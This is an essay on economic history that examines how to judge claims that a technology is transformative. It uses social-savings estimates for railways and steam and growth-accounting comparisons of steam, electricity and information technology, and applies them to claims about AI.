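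A subtler problem is crediting a technology with everything it later led to. If electricity gets credit for the computer, the internet and social media, and the three-masted ship gets credit for a step towards electricity, then the ship also deserves some credit for social media.

Suppose an online shop makes people $100 better off and could not operate without electricity, computers and the internet. Losing any one of these would eliminate the whole $100, so each technology gets credit for $100, and the total comes to $300. Each figure correctly measures what people would lose without that technology, but adding the figures together counts the same $100 three times. A ranking based on such figures would also favour old technologies, because people have had more time to build other technologies on them.

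Even over a single decade, it is hard to separate a technology's effects from those of other causes. David and Wright attribute the rapid productivity growth of American factories in the 1920s to two largely independent causes, electrification and the end of mass immigration from Europe. The end of mass immigration helped make industrial labour 50 to 70 percent more expensive, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. The two causes also reinforced each other, because a breakdown in an electrified plant could be very disruptive, which made reliable, long-serving workers more valuable. Attributing the whole gain to electricity would therefore overstate its effect by including the effects of a change in the labour market.

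Analysts can also choose how much to count as one technology. Bekar and colleagues defined electricity as a whole body of knowledge in response to Alexander Field's argument that the steam turbine mattered more than the dynamo. They acknowledge that their 2005 book, with Lipsey as lead author, seemed to put too much weight on a single invention, the practical dynamo of 1867. David and Wright similarly treated Ford's assembly methods, automated materials handling and continuous chemical processing as tributaries of electrification, partly for brevity and thematic unity, although each might count as a separate general-purpose technology.

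Either a narrow or a wide unit is defensible if the author chooses it before looking at the results. Problems arise when an author uses a narrow unit to date the invention and a wide one to add up its effects, or changes the unit after disappointing results. Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off but says that its successors keep overall progress exponential. On that view, a plateau in one technology is never evidence against the general claim.

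The criterion also becomes easier to meet if a change in any single domain is enough. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare, and refrigeration transformed the meat trade, which according to American Scientist (2007) was producing 240 million tons a year by the end of the twentieth century. Both were major changes, but an invention has many domains in which it could qualify. If there are 20 domains and an invention has an independent 5 percent chance of transforming each, it has a 64 percent chance of transforming at least one, so most such inventions would qualify.

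*Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for European policymakers by the Centre for Future Generations, mentions some demanding criteria for transformative AI, such as AI doing the majority of the world's full-time jobs or earning more than half of all wages. Because the literature was unclear, it openly adopted Allan Dafoe's broader definition, "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", which a radical change in any one of the three would meet. The report concludes that transformative impacts could come within years rather than decades. That forecast is much easier to fulfil under the broad definition than under the demanding ones.

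Finally, people often don't specify a counterfactual. Cuba provides an unusual example of Edgerton's point about alternatives. From the early 1960s its farms relied on machinery and supplies from the Soviet bloc. After the bloc collapsed in 1989, the government started a programme to breed and train oxen. Their number rose from 163,000 in 1990 to 380,000 in the late 1990s, and they replaced 40,000 tractors. Cuban farms therefore still had a source of power without those tractors. The tractor's importance depends on how much more the work cost and how much output fell without it, which these figures don't show.

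### Whether anyone can refute the claim

Bekar and colleagues argue that nobody can disprove the claim that a given technology is general-purpose unless the claim is limited to a particular time and place. They use an example from the philosopher Karl Popper. Finding an angel would prove that angels exist, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that they don't, because the searcher may have looked in the wrong place. Someone could, however, disprove the claim that a visible angel is in this room by searching the room.

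Bekar and colleagues say that historians can likewise prove a technology is general-purpose by showing that it has all six characteristics on their list. If historians don't find the evidence, they can conclude only that nobody can currently show the technology to be general-purpose, since later research might find something they missed. Bekar and colleagues make an exception for screws and felt-tipped pens, which have few enough uses for someone to list them all and find a substitute for each.

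This is a good defence against hasty refutations. Bekar and colleagues are answering researchers who used patent records to argue that electricity was not a general-purpose technology. Many uses of electricity never appeared in a patent, so a gap in those records is weak evidence for that argument.

The argument concedes a lot if it is meant to defend the label itself. Petralia (2018) quotes Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's own condition that general-purpose technologies "must be identifiable" if the concept is to be useful. Identifying them requires being able to reject candidates. If only things as simple as screws can fail the test, it is weakest for complicated technologies with many uses, which are the ones people argue about.

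Popper's reasoning also implies that, strictly speaking, nobody can prove that electricity is general-purpose. One of the six characteristics is that a technology has no close substitutes in most of its uses, and no search could conclusively prove that such substitutes don't exist.

Historians rarely need proof of this kind, though. If they look carefully where an effect should appear and do not find it, they have evidence against the effect, even if it is not conclusive. Popper's room suggests that such a search becomes possible when the claim is limited to a particular place and time. Historians can use archives to check whether "in 1930 most American factories had no alternative to electric motors at less than twice the cost", whereas "electricity has no close substitutes" is almost impossible to check.

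### Criteria that are too strict

The strictest possible criterion is also uninformative. If "transformative" requires one technology to match the whole industrial revolution, none of the 1,000 inventions clearly qualifies, so the label does not distinguish electricity from the felt-tipped pen.

Even if three inventions qualify, a negative verdict carries almost no information. Learning that an invention is not one of the three leaves 997 of 1,000 possibilities, a gain of about 0.004 bits. A positive verdict would still be very informative, so the prediction that AI will pass such a test is also informative. But there are few or no past cases from which to judge how likely that prediction is.

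A criterion can also be too strict about where the effects appear. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares the use of electric power in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century. It finds no general boost to productivity, and gains that varied widely between countries. If a transformative technology had to raise productivity growth wherever people adopted it, electricity would not qualify, and calling another technology "as transformative as electricity" would be a fairly weak claim.

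### Fuzzy boundaries and loose criteria

Bekar and colleagues are right that economists usefully sort industries into classes with fuzzy boundaries. A criterion with a fuzzy boundary can still be informative if it admits few cases. Suppose that 24 of the 1,000 inventions clearly qualify and another 20 are borderline. If only the clear cases count, learning that an invention qualifies provides about 5.4 bits of information. Counting all 20 borderline cases as well reduces this to about 4.5 bits, a loss of less than one bit. A loose criterion that admits 500 inventions reduces it by more than four bits, even if its boundary is perfectly sharp.

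Another weakness of the comparison with industries is that people who argue about whether a technology was transformative often have not agreed on what to count. Economists can count the firms in an industry or measure its capital, and then argue about where to draw the line.

### Six things a testable claim must state

A claim that a technology was or will be transformative is testable only if it specifies the outcome, its size, its breadth, the deadline, the counterfactual and the unit credited with the outcome. The statement "AI will be as transformative as electricity" specifies none of these. The table fills in all six with illustrative choices.

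| Item | What the original claim leaves open | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Productivity, health, political power or something else | Output per hour worked |
| Size | How large the change must be | At least 10 percent |
| Breadth | Which countries and how many industries | American private business, with gains of at least 5 percent in most major industries |
| Deadline | When to check | 2057 |
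| Counterfactual | What would have happened otherwise | Firms go on improving other software and machinery |
| Unit | Which technologies count as AI | Generative AI and products built directly on it, but not computer chips or earlier software |

The claim then becomes:

> By 2057, generative AI will have made output per hour worked in American private business at least 10 percent higher than it would have been if firms had kept improving other software and machinery without it. Most major industries will have gained at least 5 percent.

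Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the deadline gives AI about as long as electricity had in American factories, where adoption levelled off after some 35 years. Kishtainy suggests that AI may affect productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, if information technology is a guide. Anyone who agrees has reason to set an earlier deadline.

The 10 percent is a placeholder. A serious version would take the figure from an estimate of what electricity contributed over the same number of years, and that estimate would depend heavily on how much of the economy it covered. In the 1920s, total factor productivity rose by about 76 percent in American manufacturing but by only 22 percent in the private economy as a whole and 14 percent in farming, according to figures that David and Wright cite. These totals include every cause of growth, so electricity's own contribution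 must have been smaller.

If the best estimate in 2057 is a gain of 4 percent, the claim is false, even if everyone uses AI every day. People will still disagree about the estimate because nobody can observe the counterfactual, but they will disagree about the same quantity. Fisher and Severini think debates about whether AI will transform society involve questions that may never be fully answerable. That is probably true of the question of whether technological progress will accelerate indefinitely, but much less true of a claim with these limits.

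The comparison with electricity does little to make this claim likely, even if it is testable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars who study historical precedents for AI worry about drawing lessons from a single case and about biases in the historical record. Electricity is also a single case, and people choose it because it succeeded.

The form does not require an economic outcome. Someone who expects AI to change warfare as nuclear weapons did could name the number of wars between great powers, or the size of states' armies, as the outcome and fill in the other five items accordingly. This claim could be true without the one about productivity, and vice versa.

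## Cost savings over the next-best alternative: railways and steam

A social saving is the extra cost of doing the same work with the next-best alternative, usually given as a share of national income. The economic historian Robert Fogel developed the measure in the early 1960s to test the belief that the United States could not have grown rich without railways. Until then, according to Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, nobody had put a figure on what the railways were worth. The formula is simple:

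social saving = (price of the alternative − price of the new technology) × quantity carried or produced with the new technology

Suppose that moving a unit of freight costs 3 by canal and 2 by rail, that railways carry 40 units a year, and that national income is 1,000. The social saving is (3 − 2) × 40 = 40, or 4 percent of national income. Without railways, the country would have needed an extra 40 in labour and materials to move the same freight, leaving less for other uses.

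Historians use prices to estimate cost savings because they rarely know what a service cost to provide. This is reasonable if competition keeps prices close to costs. If a price falls but the cost does not, the lower price only transfers money from sellers to buyers.

The formula also assumes that people would have shipped just as much at the higher price. Suppose they would have shipped only 20 units at a price of 3. Railways saved them 1 on each of those units, or 20 in total. The other 20 units moved only because rail was cheaper, so moving them was worth between 2 and 3 to the shippers. If those values were evenly spread, the average gain was 0.5 a unit, which adds 10. The true gain is then 30, or 3 percent of national income instead of 4.

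The social saving overstates the true gain most for inventions that cut prices a lot. In Leunig's example, total spending on the service stays the same whatever its price. The true gain is then 69 percent of the social saving if the new technology halves the price, but only 26 percent if it cuts the price by nine-tenths. Leunig calculates that Ford's production line, which helped cut the price of a Model T from $960 in 1909 to $360 in 1916, produced a social saving of about 1 percent of US GDP. But many of the 577,036 people who bought the car in 1916 would not have paid the old price, so the true gain was probably well below 1 percent.

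### American railways in 1890

Before Fogel, historians inferred the importance of railways largely from how widely Americans used them. Fogel objected that if railways had been only slightly cheaper than canals and just as good, they would have taken nearly all the traffic while saving almost nothing.

Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) estimated the saving from railways in 1890, starting with farm products. According to a review essay by the economic historian Lance Davis, Fogel compared the cost of rail and water transport for wheat, corn, beef and pork shipped long distances from the Midwest to the East and South. He used a sample of 30 of the 825 possible routes between pairs of cities. Water rates were low but left out costs such as lost cargo, extra loading, slower journeys and the months when canals froze, so he added these. The saving on these shipments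 came to only 0.6 percent of gross national product (GNP), a measure close to GDP.

On shorter trips from farms to regional markets, the alternative to rail was often a horse-drawn wagon. *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck, 2025) lists the freight rates that Fogel used: 0.63 cents per ton-mile by rail, 0.49 cents by river and 23.1 cents by wagon. Rivers were cheaper than railways where they were available, but wagons cost about 37 times as much as rail.

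For some farms, hauling the crop by wagon would have cost more than the crop was worth. In one version of the estimate, Fogel therefore assumed that farmers would have abandoned such land, and he counted the lost value of the land instead. In this version, the saving on shorter trips was 2.1 percent of GNP. It fell to about 1 percent if Americans had also improved their roads and built 37 more canals, totaling 5,000 miles. Fogel had planned these canals in detail, checking the gradients along each route.

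He then extended the results to all freight, rather crudely in Leunig's view, but not to passengers. The saving was at most 4.7 percent of GNP, even assuming that the extra canals were not built and every shipment still took place.

Fogel concluded that railways had not been indispensable. Since no other industry was likely to have mattered more, he also concluded that "no single innovation was vital for economic growth" in the nineteenth century. Crafts (2003), in *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras*, relates this result to the wider puzzle that dramatic inventions often have little visible effect on national productivity figures.

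Leunig points out that an overestimate suited Fogel's purpose, because if even an inflated figure is small, railways cannot have been indispensable. However, a technology can be very valuable without being indispensable, and 4.7 percent of national income is a lot for one technology. Davis makes the effect sound smaller by saying that, without railways, Americans would have reached the income level of 1 January 1890 by 31 March of that year. If income per person was growing by about 2 percent a year, a three-month delay is about right for the long-distance saving of 0.6 percent, but a loss of 4.7 percent would have taken more than two years to make up.

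The 4.7 percent estimate is also disputed. Albert Fishlow, who did a similar study of American railways before the Civil War, argued that the true figure for 1890 was at least 10 percent. Leunig sees this disagreement between two excellent scholars as a reason not to treat any one estimate as authoritative.

### Steam engines and British railways

The estimates for early steam power are even smaller. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002) reports the historian G. N. von Tunzelmann's estimate that, without James Watt's improved steam engine, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower. The alternative was an older steam engine, which burned about 30 pounds of coal to do the work Watt's engine did with 12.5. When von Tunzelmann assumed that water and wind would replace all steam engines, the estimated reduction was 0.2 percent.

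One reason is the date, since Britain had about 35,000 horsepower of steam engines in 1800 and more than 9 million in the early twentieth century. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) estimates that the annual cost of one steam horsepower, adjusted for inflation, fell from £7.90 in 1870 to £4.00 in 1910. Across all the engines in use in 1910, the saving was equal to 1.84 percent of GDP. This figure compares the engines of 1910 with those of 1870, so it leaves out whatever steam was already saving over water power by 1870.

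Bottomley (2024) argues in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* that such estimates are too low for two reasons. The first is that they rest partly on factory inspectors' reports, which missed many engines. In Suffolk, for example, the inspectors' return for 1870 listed 630 silk workers, while the census a few months later found 1,708. The return also listed more foundry workers in the town of Ipswich than in the whole county of Suffolk, which includes Ipswich. Bottomley compiled a new count of Suffolk's engines and found far more steam power than earlier estimates implied, especially in manufacturing.

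The second reason is that water and wind could not always replace steam, even where only modest power was needed. If there was no alternative, there is no price to put in the formula, and the loss is the value of whatever people could not have produced without steam.

Bottomley's evidence mostly concerns the period after 1800, so it casts less doubt on von Tunzelmann's result for 1800 itself. Von Tunzelmann relied on a count of 1,330 engines built in the eighteenth century, which later researchers raised to 2,500. But even if his estimate of the saving rose in proportion, it would still be below 0.4 percent of national income.

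British railways saved much more than early steam engines did. G. R. Hawke estimated that they saved £9.7 million in England and Wales in 1850, or about 1.9 percent of British GDP. The saving grew as railways became more efficient and carried more. For freight alone, Hawke estimated a saving of 4.1 percent in 1865, and James Foreman-Peck later extended the estimate to 1890, obtaining 10.2 percent. *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology* (Crafts, 2004) collects these freight figures and those in the table.

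| Country | Year | Social saving from rail freight (percent of national income) |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 1865 | 4.1 |
| United States | 1890 | 4.7 |
| Russia | 1907 | 4.6 |
| India | 1900 | 9.0 |
| Brazil | 1913 | 18.0 |
| Argentina | 1913 | 26.0 |
| Mexico | 1910 | 31.5 |

All these figures assume that people would have shipped the same amount without railways. Crafts suggests halving them as a rule of thumb, since people would have shipped less.

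The quality of the alternative probably explains much of the variation. Britain and the United States already had good water transport, while Mexico and Brazil had few canals, so their railways mostly replaced expensive road transport. Fogel calculated that if wagons had been the only alternative in the United States, the saving would have been more than a third of national income. Russia's low figure is harder to explain. Leunig mentions several possibilities, including too few railway lines, good rivers, and flat land that made wagons cheaper.

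### What the method leaves out

A social saving could also be too low for several other reasons. One is imperfect competition among the firms that use the new technology. Suppose a furniture maker with few competitors sells chairs for $10 that cost $8 to make and deliver. If cheaper freight leads the firm to lower its price slightly and sell more chairs, each extra chair is still worth more to the buyer than it costs to supply. This gain is in addition to the saving on freight. Crafts cites an estimate that such gains added about 10 percent to the usual measure of transport benefits in Britain in the late 1990s.

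The economist Paul David raised the problem of economies of scale in 1969. Cheap transport lets a firm serve a larger market, and some firms' costs fall as they grow. David suggested that the full benefits could be ten times the social saving but did not name any industries in which this had happened. Leunig gives the example of Sears, whose mail-order catalogue of 1897 ran to 786 pages. Sears could buy and distribute goods cheaply because of its size, which depended on fast, reliable nationwide deliveries that canals could not have provided.

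Cheap transport also lets firms move closer to one another while still serving distant customers, which can make them more productive. Simulations cited by Crafts suggest that the total benefits of a transport improvement could be as much as 50 percent larger when such effects are included. But Crafts and Abay Mulatu found that the effect was small for Britain in 1911, where cities such as Birmingham and Manchester had already grown up around canals.

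Finally, the method holds all other technology fixed, so it ignores any inventions that railways or steam engines may have prompted. Von Tunzelmann found little sign of such inventions in the early textile industry, where inventors had developed all the famous machines for other sources of power. He thought steam began to matter for textile invention only from about 1847.

Holding technology fixed can also overstate the saving, because engineers in a country without railways would have had more reason to improve canals and roads. Fogel's lower estimates for shorter trips allowed for extra canals and better roads. But he held the price of shipping by water constant, and larger canals and boats might have lowered it.

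### Market access and land values

Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck took a different approach in a study of American farmland published in 2016. They estimated each county's market access, a measure of how cheaply it could trade with other places. In its simpler form, the measure is:

market access of a county = sum, over all other counties, of population ÷ (cost of trading with that county)^θ

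The exponent θ describes how sharply trade falls as trade costs rise. A large city nearby adds much more to a county's market access than a small town that is expensive to reach.

Railway companies tended to build lines where they expected growth, so a county with a new railway might have prospered without it. Measuring market access helps with this common problem, because a county's access also changed when companies built lines hundreds of miles away, and those changes had less to do with the county's own prospects.

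Donaldson and Hornbeck used land values to measure the benefit. Workers and capital can move to wherever they earn most, but land cannot, so the advantages of a good location tend to raise the price of land. They estimated how land values responded to market access, then calculated what land would have been worth in 1890 without railways. The loss was equivalent to 3.2 percent of national income a year. Fogel used a quite different method, and his comparable figure is similar, at 2.7 percent (0.6 percent for long-distance farm freight plus 2.1 percent for shorter trips).

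### Why the latest estimate is several times Fogel's

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, extended the market-access approach to manufacturing and found a loss of about 27 percent of GDP. They call this a loss of aggregate productivity, by which they mean the total value of output minus the cost of the inputs. It is not a fall in labour productivity or in TFP as economists usually define them. They reached the figure in four steps:

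1. **They measured the gap between revenue and costs.** In census data for 1860 to 1880, manufacturers in an average county spent about 80 percent of their revenue on materials, labour and capital. Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume that doubling all inputs would double output. In that case, another $80 of inputs would have produced about $100 of goods. Firms may have stayed too small because they had market power or could not borrow.
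2. **They estimated how railways affected the size of local industry.** Between 1860 and 1880, counties with larger gains in market access expanded faster. Their factories did not become noticeably more efficient, and the gap between revenue and costs did not shrink. But because the extra inputs produced more than they cost, expansion itself made the country richer.
3. **They removed the railways from a model of the economy in 1890.** Freight had to go by water or wagon, and production shrank. They assumed that workers would have left the country, or never come, unless they could live as well as before. The population was then 66 percent lower, and the use of inputs fell by about two-thirds.
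4. **They calculated the value of the lost production.** Weighted by revenue, the average gap was about 13 percent of sales. Total sales were about 1.6 times GDP, because firms also sell to one another. Multiplying the gap by this ratio and by the fall in inputs (1.11 in logarithms) gives 0.13 × 1.6 × 1.11 ≈ 0.23, a loss of about 21 percent. Most of the remaining loss arises because production moves away from counties where the gap was largest.

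Fogel's method leaves out this loss because he assumed that the same shipments, and so the same production, would have continued at a higher cost. He thought this made the social saving an upper limit, since people could have saved money by giving up the least valuable shipments. But if production is worth more than it costs, giving it up is a further loss, and the social saving is no longer an upper limit.

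Land values also do not reflect the loss, because landowners do not receive the gap between revenue and costs. In Hornbeck and Rotemberg's own model, the fall in land values alone is 3.5 percent of GNP, close to the earlier 3.2 percent. Their much larger total therefore comes from the gaps between revenue and costs, not from a different view of how railways affected trade.

The 27 percent loss is for a country with only a third as many people, so it is not a loss per person. If the population stays the same, the loss from lower production is 5.5 percent. Hornbeck and Rotemberg add Fogel's 2.7 percent for the direct cost of transport, for a total of about 8 percent, three times Fogel's estimate. Keeping the population the same makes the comparison fairer, although workers' real wages also fall by a third in this version of the model. Without immigrants and their American-born children, the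 population would have been 33 percent lower, and the loss from lower production would have been 14 percent.

The results also depend heavily on the gaps, which Hornbeck and Rotemberg measured in manufacturing and assumed were similar in farming. If there were no gaps outside manufacturing, the 27 percent falls to 16.5 percent, and if there were none at all, this part of the loss disappears. Any costs that the census missed would also make the gaps look too large. But the gaps are smaller than those in modern American manufacturing, so the result does not require the nineteenth-century economy to have been unusually inefficient.

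### Wide use and good substitutes

People can use a technology everywhere and still save little if they have a good substitute, as with Edgerton's paper-clips. The busiest American railways were the trunk lines between major cities, but Fishlow attributed only 8 percent of the total social saving to them. Many ran along routes that already had good water transport. The most valuable lines replaced wagons.

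The cost of the alternative also matters outside transport. Gerben Bakker estimated that the social saving from cinema over live entertainment in 1938 was 2.3 percent of GDP in the United States but only 0.32 percent in Britain, largely because live shows were much cheaper in Britain.

This is the reasoning behind definitions that require a general-purpose technology to have no close substitutes. But the cost of a substitute matters more than whether one exists. In Hornbeck and Rotemberg's model, Fogel's extra canals would have prevented only 12 percent of the loss from removing the railways, while a railway network with prices twice as high would have prevented 67 percent.

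## Growth accounting for steam, electricity and computing

A social saving is an estimate of what a technology was worth in a particular year. Growth accounting estimates how much it added to growth each year, so economists can use it to compare technologies from different centuries. The method starts with an equation for the output of the whole economy:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity (TFP). The exponent α describes how strongly output responds to capital. In growth rates, the equation becomes:

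growth in output = (α × growth in capital) + ((1 − α) × growth in labour) + TFP growth

Economists can't observe α directly, so they usually assume that competition makes firms pay for each input what an extra unit of it adds to output. In that case α equals capital's share of national income, which they can measure. They can also measure output, capital and labour. TFP growth is the residual, meaning the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour doesn't account for.

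*Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) applies the method to Britain between 1830 and 1860, with land as a third input. GDP grew by 2.3 percent a year. Capital grew by 2.9 percent a year and had a weight of 0.35, so it contributed 1.02 percentage points. Labour grew by 1.1 percent and had a weight of 0.50, so it contributed 0.55 points. Land contributed only 0.02 points, and the remaining 0.71 points are TFP growth.

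To find the contribution of one technology, economists separate its capital from other capital, and the industry that makes it from other industries. For labour productivity, the equation is then:

growth in labour productivity =
(income share of the technology's capital × growth in that capital per hour worked)
\+ (sales of the industry that makes it ÷ GDP × TFP growth in that industry)
\+ (income share of other capital × growth in other capital per hour worked)
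\+ (sales of other industries ÷ GDP × TFP growth in those industries)

The top two lines show the technology's contribution. For information technology, the first covers the computers, software and telecommunications equipment that firms use throughout the economy, and the second covers efficiency gains among the firms that make this equipment. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel used this approach for American computing in 2000, and the economic historian Nicholas Crafts adapted it to steam and electricity.

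### Why a small industry adds little to growth

Each term in the equation is a growth rate multiplied by a weight, so even very fast growth adds little if the weight is small. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001) reports that the American stock of computer hardware grew by 28.8 percent a year between 1974 and 1990. But hardware's share of income was only about 1 percent, so it added less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth.

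A large industry that improves slowly can contribute more to national TFP growth than a small one that improves quickly. Electric utilities had the fastest TFP growth of any American sector between 1899 and 1941, at 5 percent a year, but Crafts and Woltjer report that the utilities accounted for only 5 percent of national TFP growth. In Britain between 1780 and 1860, the fastest sector was cotton textiles, at 1.9 percent a year, but the industry was so large that it accounted for 26 percent of national TFP growth.

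Early steam power was a very small part of the British economy. Between 1800 and 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, but steam engines earned only about 0.4 percent of national income. The growing stock of engines therefore added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Farms and most services hardly used steam. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 percent of British workers, according to Crafts's *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020).

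For British railways, the growth rate of capital per worker and its weight, measured by profits as a share of GDP, peaked at different times. Railway capital per worker grew by 22.8 percent a year between 1830 and 1850, when railway profits were only 0.6 percent of GDP. Between 1870 and 1910, profits were 2.7 percent of GDP, but capital per worker grew by only 0.4 percent a year. Railways contributed most to growth between 1850 and 1870, when they were already fairly large and still expanding and improving quickly.

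### Steam in Britain from 1870 to 1910

For steam engines in factories and mines, Crafts started from the social saving of 1.84 percent of GDP and turned it into a contribution to growth:

1. **Saving.** In a typical Lancashire textile mill, the yearly cost of one steam horsepower, including coal, labour, interest and wear, fell from £7.9 to £4.0 after inflation. Multiplying the difference by Britain's 9.659 million steam horsepower gives about £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP.
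2. **TFP contribution.** Dividing 1.84 percent by 40 years gives slightly less than 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.
3. **Capital deepening.** Horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, and steam engines earned 2.2 percent of national income. Multiplying these gives 0.09 points a year.

The total is 0.14 percentage points a year. The calculation uses the falling cost of steam power to measure productivity. If wages and other input prices stay the same, and competition keeps prices close to costs, a supplier can charge less only by using fewer inputs for each horsepower.

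The TFP contribution is a social saving expressed as a yearly rate, so it too probably overstates the gain. Firms would have bought less power at the old price. The calculation also applies the costs of one kind of mill to the whole country.

Railways contributed another 0.07 points a year and steamships 0.10, which brings the total for steam to 0.31. An earlier draft by Crafts left out steamships and gave 0.21, so including this one use of steam raised the estimate by about half.

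### Steam, electricity and information technology compared

The table shows contributions to annual growth in labour productivity, in percentage points. The British figures measure productivity per worker instead of per hour. The totals leave out spillovers except where the table gives a separate figure for them.

| Technology and period | Capital deepening | TFP growth in supplying it | Total | Source |
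|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steam, Britain** | | | | |
| 1760–1800 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.01 | Crafts, 2004 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 | same |
| 1830–50 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | same |
| 1850–70 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.41 | same |
| 1870–1910 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.31 | same |
| **Electricity, United States** | | | | |
| 1899–1929 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 (0.54 with spillovers) | Crafts, 2002 |
| 1899–1919 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | Crafts and Woltjer, 2021 |
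| 1919–29 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 (0.37 with spillovers) | same |
| 1929–41 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | same |
| **Information technology, United States** | | | | |
| 1974–90 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.61 | Crafts, 2002 |
| 1974–90 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.68 | Crafts, 2003 |
| 1991–95 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.87 | same |
| 1996–2001 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.79 | same |
| 1974–95 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 | Crafts and Woltjer, 2021 |
| 1995–2004 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.50 | same |
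| 2004–12 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 | same |

The two figures for information technology in 1974–90 differ because Oliner and Sichel revised their estimates between Crafts's papers. Their main revision was a higher estimate of TFP growth in the industries that made the equipment.

The later figures for information technology come from *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013). The paper found that information technology still contributed significantly to growth after 2004, but without the boost of the previous decade. The series ends in 2012, so it does not cover generative AI.

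The estimates for electricity changed much more. Averaging the 2021 figures over 1899–1929 gives about 0.19 points a year with spillovers, roughly a third of the 2002 estimate. Crafts had deliberately chosen high estimates for the older technologies so that any lead for computing would be convincing. For example, his 2001 paper applied electricity's 1925 share of capital to the whole period from 1899, although the share was smaller in the early years.

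In *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) produced new productivity estimates for 38 American industries between 1899 and 1941. They measured workers' skills more carefully and found that TFP had grown more slowly than economists had thought.

### Why steam never matched computing

Steam contributed most in 1850–70, at 0.41 points a year. Information technology was already contributing 0.68 points a year in 1974–90, before the boom of the late 1990s. The result also holds within Britain alone, where information technology contributed 0.57 points a year in 1990–95 and 0.97 in 1995–2000, according to estimates that Crafts cites.

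Capital deepening contributed more to growth in the case of information technology than in the case of steam because information technology capital grew faster. The income shares used to weight that growth were almost equal. Steam engines, railways and steamships together earned about 3.5 percent of British national income in 1850–70, and information technology earned 3.3 percent of American business income in 1974–90. But steam capital per worker grew by about 6 percent a year, while information technology capital per hour grew by about 12 percent, largely because computer prices were falling rapidly. The price of steam power fell far more slowly.

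Computers were already making an unusually large contribution to growth by historical standards in 1987, when the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Crafts suggests that the real puzzle may be why people expected so much of them.

His argument is persuasive because Solow was looking at total productivity growth. American labour productivity grew by only 1.36 percent a year in 1974–90. Information technology accounted for half of that, so growth was disappointing because everything else contributed so little. Growth was much faster in 1899–1929, but electricity accounted for only a quarter of it, even on the high 2002 estimate.

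The comparison with steam is not entirely fair, though. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. If a new computer costs the same as last year's but is twice as powerful, they record a large fall in price and a large rise in the amount of computing equipment. Historians have no such price series for steam engines. They measure the stock in horsepower, which captures the main thing users wanted but misses some other improvements.

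Crafts estimated the effect of these adjustments by comparing American figures with British ones, which did not yet use them. The adjustments added slightly less than 0.1 points to capital deepening and a similar amount to TFP growth. Removing them would reduce computing's contribution in 1974–90 from 0.68 to about 0.5 points, still above steam's highest figure.

Yearly rates also favour a technology that spreads quickly over one that spreads slowly for longer. Crafts warned in 2004 that it was too early to say whether computing's total effect would be larger than steam's. The yearly contributions in the table add up to about 26 points for steam over 150 years and about 35 for information technology between 1974 and 2012. If the quality adjustments added 0.2 points a year throughout, removing them would lower computing's total to about 27. Computing would then have contributed about as much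 as steam in a quarter of the time.

Electricity's total is much lower, at about 8 points between 1899 and 1941, even with spillovers included. This is surprising because electricity is the example of a transformative technology that writers use most often. The total leaves out everything electricity contributed after 1941. Crafts and Woltjer also call the electricity estimates more tentative than the others, partly because improvements in electrical equipment are hard to measure. But they doubt that better price data for electric motors would bring electricity's total close to computing's.

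Technologies that add little to productivity each year can still be important because the gains accumulate. At 0.31 points a year, steam would have made British workers about 13 percent more productive over the 40 years to 1910. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, describes the effects of all three technologies on productivity as big, although those of steam and electricity came only after a long lag.

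### Spillovers in the residual

The equation includes spillovers in other industries' TFP growth and doesn't credit them to the technology. Crafts and Woltjer say economists have no agreed method for measuring spillovers.

The estimate for electricity relies on David and Wright's statistical comparison of American manufacturing industries, which found that TFP growth accelerated more in the 1920s in industries that had adopted more electric motors. Their results implied that adopting the motors added 2.4 percentage points a year to TFP growth in manufacturing. Manufacturing was about 30 percent of the economy, so Crafts added 0.7 points a year for the 1920s, bringing electricity's total contribution in that decade to 0.98 points a year. The 2021 version adds 0.23 points for spillovers, for a total of 0.37.

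Such a comparison cannot easily separate the effect of electric motors from that of other changes in the same factories. The industries that bought the most motors may also have had better managers or gained more from a stable workforce. In an earlier version of the 2019 study, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) rejected the claim that spillovers from great inventions such as electricity drove American TFP growth. They attributed that growth mainly to an innovation system that made it easy for new firms and methods to replace old ones.

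Crafts made a deliberately generous assumption for steam, crediting it with all TFP growth in cotton textiles between 1830 and 1860. That growth was about 2 percent a year, and the industry's output was about 10 percent of GDP, so the assumption adds 0.2 percentage points a year to steam's contribution. The total would then be about 0.46 points, still below computing's in 1974–90. Spillovers may have been larger later in the century. The Corliss engine, which British firms began to install in 1861, delivered smoother power and used less energy, and it may have helped factories grow and cluster together.

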